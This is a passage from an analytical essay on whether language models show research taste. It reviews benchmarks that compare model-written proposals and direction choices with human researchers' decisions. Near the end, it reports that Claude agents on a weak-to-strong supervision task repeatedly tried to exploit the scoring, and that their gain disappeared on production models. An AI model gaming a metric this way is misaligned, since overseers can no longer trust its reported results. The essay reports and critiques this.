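The reply succeeds against the claim that models are uniquely bound by past approval, but not against the practical worry. Human judges have different prejudices, so an unfashionable researcher can try elsewhere. Suppose each of 20 funders independently has a 5% chance of supporting her. The chance that at least one will do so is

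1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If all 20 rely on the same model and it rejects her proposal, she has no chance. Gong and colleagues suggest using models to fast-track or quickly reject the cases about which the models are most confident, but not to replace peer review. On the most confident tenth of predictions, their trained models predicted journal tiers correctly 94.6% of the time on average. But a proposal that breaks with everything a field has published could be among those the model rejects most confidently.

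On the other hand, most unfashionable ideas are unfashionable for good reasons. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish. In a blinded expert review, the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst. The more plausible explanation is that most of these ideas were weak, although the experts may have had the prejudices of their field.

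### What a better test would need

A better test would distinguish what experts thought at the time from what later proved important. It would cut off the evidence at one date and take the labels from a much later one. *Proof of Time* does this over a short period, with evidence that stops in January 2025 for most models and labels from November 2025. Ten months is enough to keep the answers out of the evidence, but it can be too short to show which research matters. Biologists, for example, took 34 years to recognise the importance of Mendel's work.

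If researchers waited decades to see which proposals mattered, the models they had tested would no longer be in use. They could instead give a vintage model, trained only on text from before 1931, pairs of scientific proposals from the 1920s and ask it which proposal in each pair was more important. They could then compare its answers with the judgement of today's historians and scientists about which turned out to matter more. This test would face the same difficulties as the Einstein test, because current vintage models are weak and some later text leaks into their training data.

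The test should include ideas that journals or funders rejected. *TastyBench* used only published papers with at least 20 citations, so it could not show whether a model recognises a good idea that everyone else overlooked. But nobody knows what would have happened if someone had pursued the rejected ideas. Researchers can find out when the experiments are cheap. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had a program attempt all 415 experiments that models proposed, including those the models ranked last. This would be far too expensive for a ten-year research programme, but a funder could support a few proposals at random and follow what became of them.

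People would have to judge the same proposals with the same information and enough time to think. The test would also need about 1,070 independent pairs, more than eleven times as many as *TASTE* has, to get a margin of error of three percentage points around a score near 50%. Testers should report different kinds of success separately, as *SciImpact* (2026) does with several measures of impact, including best-paper awards. A single score would not show whether a model is good at predicting prizes or at predicting which work others will use.

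The most informative cases would be those in which experts changed their minds. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs and the experts' original verdict held up in 900. A model that always agrees with the original verdict will score 90% but get the other 100 wrong. Another model might get 790 of the 900 and 60 of the 100 right, scoring 85%. The second model would score lower, but a funder who already has the experts' opinions would learn more from it.

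## Can models choose good questions themselves?

Before a funder can rank proposals, someone has to think of them. Researchers have tested whether models can do this too, by asking them to write proposals, pick a project's next direction or suggest the next step in an experiment. The results conflict, partly because each test compares models with a different selection of human decisions.

### Proposals compared with what researchers did next

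*IdeaTaste* (Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) had six language models search the literature of four areas of AI research, as it stood at the end of 2025, and write more than 90,000 research proposals. It compared these with the papers that people in the same areas released between January and August 2026. The number of papers per area ranged from 1,136 on automating research to 5,188 on the systems that train and run AI models.

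One measure is how far a proposal and a paper draw on the same earlier work. If A and B are the sets of works they cite, their overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, if a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and share five, the overlap is five out of 35 distinct works, or about 14%. Zhong and colleagues matched every proposal with the paper it overlapped most and every paper with the proposal it overlapped most. They averaged the overlaps in each direction, then combined the two averages into one score.

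Comparing ideas takes more steps. A language model reduces each abstract to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each human paper, software finds the five most similar proposals, and another model decides which parts of the paper any of them shares. Rare agreements count for more. If p is the share of human papers that agree with a similar human paper on some part, that part gets the weight

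w = −log₂ p

Among the papers on AI systems, 28% share a problem with another paper but only 4% share an approach, so a shared problem has a weight of about 1.8 and a shared approach has a weight of about 4.6.

Human papers mostly differ from one another too, so Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against each other and called the result the human level. On average, the models reached about 26% of this level for cited works and 18% for ideas. The raw idea scores averaged about 2% for models and 12% for people.

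The comparison favours people in two ways. Each human paper had more than a thousand other papers to match, but usually only 300 proposals in each set from a model. This explains little of the gap, because two models' scores rose only slowly as they wrote more proposals, up to the number of papers. People writing in 2026 could also read each other's new work, and nobody can correct for that afterwards. On the other hand, four of the six models came out in 2026 and might have seen some of the papers in training, though this does not seem to have helped them, since the two older models matched more human ideas.

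The gap is largest in the specific parts of an idea. These are the shares of human papers on AI systems that found a match when the models had been given topics:

| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

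The topics considerably widened the range of the proposals. Zhong and colleagues labelled every document on automated research with the tasks it works on. The human papers had 200 different labels, while the same number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 36 when the model chose its own topics. When it received topics and could read proposals from an earlier round, its proposals had 192. The model could therefore write proposals about many more questions than the few it kept returning to on its own.

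### Poor taste or different taste?

A proposal that matches no human paper may be a bad idea, or a good one that nobody else has pursued. One of the 2026 papers concerns models that divide their work among many specialised parts, called experts, and lose time moving the experts in and out of memory. The paper's method retrains the model to reuse recent experts more often. For the same problem, Qwen3.8-27B proposed predicting which experts the model will need and loading them in advance, without changing the model. This difference is no reason to think Qwen3.8-27B's proposal is worse.

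Zhong and colleagues accept that matching few human ideas does not by itself mean a model's proposals are poor, and their results support this. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but its proposals scored 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals overlapped less with papers from before 2026 than the new human papers did (about 4–6% against 10% on the weighted measure), so repeating old research does not explain the mismatch either. This is evidence against the view that the system can only restate what it has read. But low overlap does not make a proposal good, because people have good reasons to continue earlier work, and a pointless proposal can be very different from anything in the literature.

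To judge quality more directly, eleven experienced reviewers rated 192 documents without being told which were proposals and which were papers. Half of the proposals had ideas with a counterpart among the papers, and vice versa.

| Document | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Human paper with a counterpart | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Model proposal with a counterpart | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Human paper without one | 49.0 | 72.4 |
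| Model proposal without one | 37.9 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The evidence for this is the reviewers' ratings of feasibility and likelihood of success, since the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals hardly differ. With 48 proposals in each group, chance could explain part of the eight-point difference in expected success.

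The larger gap between papers and proposals has other possible explanations. Reviewers saw the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked. In 86% of reviews, they also guessed that the proposal was AI-generated, so the blinding was weak and suspicion may have lowered some scores.

Nobody carried out the proposals, and ratings of untested ideas can mislead. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Chenglei Si and others in which model ideas were initially rated higher than human ones, but the gap narrowed after researchers carried out both. Most of the unmatched proposals are probably ordinary weak ideas, but the study cannot identify the exceptions.

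### A preference for combining things

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied what kinds of ideas models produce. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and used a language model to identify the four to eight earlier papers that probably led to each one. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers and asked each model to propose a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and machine ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and how they addressed it.

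Of the human ideas, 12.1% started from the complaint that existing lines of work were disconnected, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of each model's ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main content of 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. In a closer analysis of two models, "integrate" was the main operation in 34% of their ideas and 2% of the human ones. People replaced one component of a method, or separated two things that earlier work had mixed together, more often than the models did.

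Chen and colleagues measured the overall difference between two sets of ideas as

½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of human and model ideas in category c. On the kind of gap, the model closest to people scored 0.348, so more than a third of its ideas would have to change category to give the human distribution.

Longer reasoning strengthened the preference. The share of ideas about disconnected work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Summaries of the full papers didn't reduce this share in either model. The two models' ideas also resembled each other more than either set resembled the human idea, so a laboratory that asks several models for suggestions may get less variety than it expects.

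The set-up encourages combination, because someone asked to find a gap across half a dozen papers will naturally think of connecting them. Chen and colleagues report that the preference did not depend much on the wording of the prompt, but every version started with a handful of papers, whereas a researcher may start with a failed experiment or an odd measurement. The human ideas had also survived months of work and, in most cases, peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. People may also think of many combinations and drop most of them before writing a paper.

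Combining known techniques has produced important discoveries, including in mathematics, so a narrow range of ideas isn't necessarily bad. But a model that proposes a combination half the time, whatever the papers are about, is probably doing so out of habit rather than because it suits the problem.

### Picking a project's next direction

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested models on a smaller decision, the choice between two next directions for a research project. The project's authors had recommended one direction, and the other was a plausible one from a similar paper. Each model was given the project's goal, the hypotheses its authors had tested and the main results. The 80 pairs of directions came from 19 machine-learning papers, and each of the eight models was given every pair in both orders.

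A model guessing at random would pick the authors' direction both times in 25% of pairs and the alternative both times in another 25%. The eight models picked the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. Their choices were therefore much more consistent than random guesses would be, and leaned towards the authors' direction.

This lean does not require much judgement. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer in wording and subject to the description of the project. A program that chose the more similar text would have agreed with the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the models did.

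Ten people tried 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction in 61% of their answers. Each person saw a given pair in only one order, and many pairs had just a few answers, so the results are not enough to rank people against models.

Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choice as correct, and one case shows why. A system that passes tasks between AI agents chose the right agent 90% of the time. The authors wanted to improve the software that coordinates the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to make the system more reliable over long tasks, because a series of ten such choices would all be right only

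0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

of the time. That is a good reason, whatever the authors had in mind. When the prompt told Claude to predict the authors' choice instead, it picked their direction. Some disagreements therefore come from a model's view of what would be worth doing, and not from failing to guess what the authors wanted.

But people wrote both of the directions in the test, and a model could choose sensibly between them without being able to think of either itself.

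### Learning to propose what people will cite

Tong and colleagues, who trained a model to predict which papers collect more citations, also used it to train a model that proposes ideas. The second model reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The citation judge compares every pair of them, and each idea earns the reward

r = number of wins / (G − 1)

where G is the number of ideas. If there are five and one of them beats three of the other four, its reward is 0.75. Training makes ideas like the winners more probable.

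After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two such models beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. Much of this gain had little to do with citations. The model still won 73.0% of comparisons when Tong and colleagues used a judge that had not learned from citations. Training also raised its average win rate against three stronger models from 30.3% to 54.2%. It won most comparisons with GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

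The same three models picked the winning ideas by majority vote. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write ideas that language models rate as likely to have an impact, but nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they would. Training against an automatic judge can also reward a convincing abstract over a good experiment. Even if the ideas did attract citations, these may measure popularity rather than importance, as noted earlier. The model also started each time from a highly cited paper, so that paper's readers had in effect chosen the subject.

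### Better next steps than people's mistakes

Some evidence from inside an AI company looks more favourable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a model into engineering and research, where research includes deciding which experiments to run and which ideas to try next. To measure how well models make these decisions, the company used records of open-ended research its staff had done with Claude.

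*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a commentary on the test, explains that Anthropic picked moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model only what had happened before then, and asked it for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. According to a wiki summary, *anthropic recursive self improvement*, the test covered 129 cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher in 51% of them, and the later Claude Mythos Preview in 64%.

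These scores do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. If someone collects the moves that lost a strong chess player her games, even a weaker player will often suggest better ones, because the collection contains only mistakes. The same applies to Anthropic's test, so a model with exactly the researchers' judgement should win more than half the time. By that standard, 51% is a poor score, and nobody knows how far above 50% a model would have to score to equal the researchers.

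The judge's information also favoured the model. The judge had information that the person's step had led to trouble, but nobody had taken the model's step, so any problems with it remained hidden. A Claude model may also rate reasoning like its own more highly.

The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because a bias that affects both scores equally cancels out in the difference. With 129 cases, though, the margin of error on the 64% alone is about eight percentage points. A stronger test would choose moments at random and carry out both steps.

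### When people set the problem

Larger pieces of work give mixed results even when people choose the question. The Decoder's *claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on training a strong model with the help of a weaker one. This is a small version of the problem of controlling an AI that is more capable than its supervisors. The usual measure of success is

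(score after training − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one could reach 80 with perfect supervision, a score of 64.6 recovers 23% of the gap and 79.4 recovers 97%. According to the wiki summary, two human researchers recovered about 23% after a week, and the agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work.

Anthropic's staff had chosen both the problem and the scoring. The agents repeatedly tried to exploit the scoring instead of solving the problem. The gain disappeared when Anthropic applied the winning method to its own production models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers the task unusually well suited to automation.

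In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that a good question and good engineering are not enough. A researcher must also judge, during the work, which results matter and what would make them convincing.

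### A step, a project or a programme?

In these studies, models seem to make small decisions well and large ones badly, but much of this contrast could come from how the researchers selected the human decisions. Mythos Preview often improved on a person's next step, while most models' proposals for whole projects got lower ratings than human papers. Anthropic compared models with people's known mistakes, whereas Zhong and colleagues compared them with ideas that people had thought worth finishing and releasing. The models would probably have lost more often against the best decisions of Anthropic's researchers, and the proposals might have looked much better against ideas that people had abandoned.

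*IdeaTaste* also contains evidence that models don't simply do worse on bigger decisions. Choosing a project's problem is a bigger decision than choosing its approach, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closer to the human level on problems than on approaches.

Models can learn to make small research decisions more easily than large ones, because small decisions give developers far more feedback for training and testing. The next step in an AI experiment may show its result within hours, and a company that records 1,000 such results can estimate a model's success rate to within about three percentage points. A research programme may take ten years, and the results of ten programmes would give an estimate only to within about 31 points.

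The next step in an experiment also serves a purpose that the person running it has already chosen. Someone choosing a research programme has to decide which purposes deserve ten years of work, and none of these tests covers that decision. In mathematics, too, OpenAI has not said which of the problems behind its 722 manuscripts the model chose.

The companies' own accounts suggest that people still make the largest decisions. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people set its research priorities. In the same month, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude may not have chosen the questions behind it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

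These accounts describe how much the companies let models decide, which may differ from what the models could decide well. A company might have people set its priorities because its models choose badly, or because it wants people to remain responsible for the choice even if the models would choose well.
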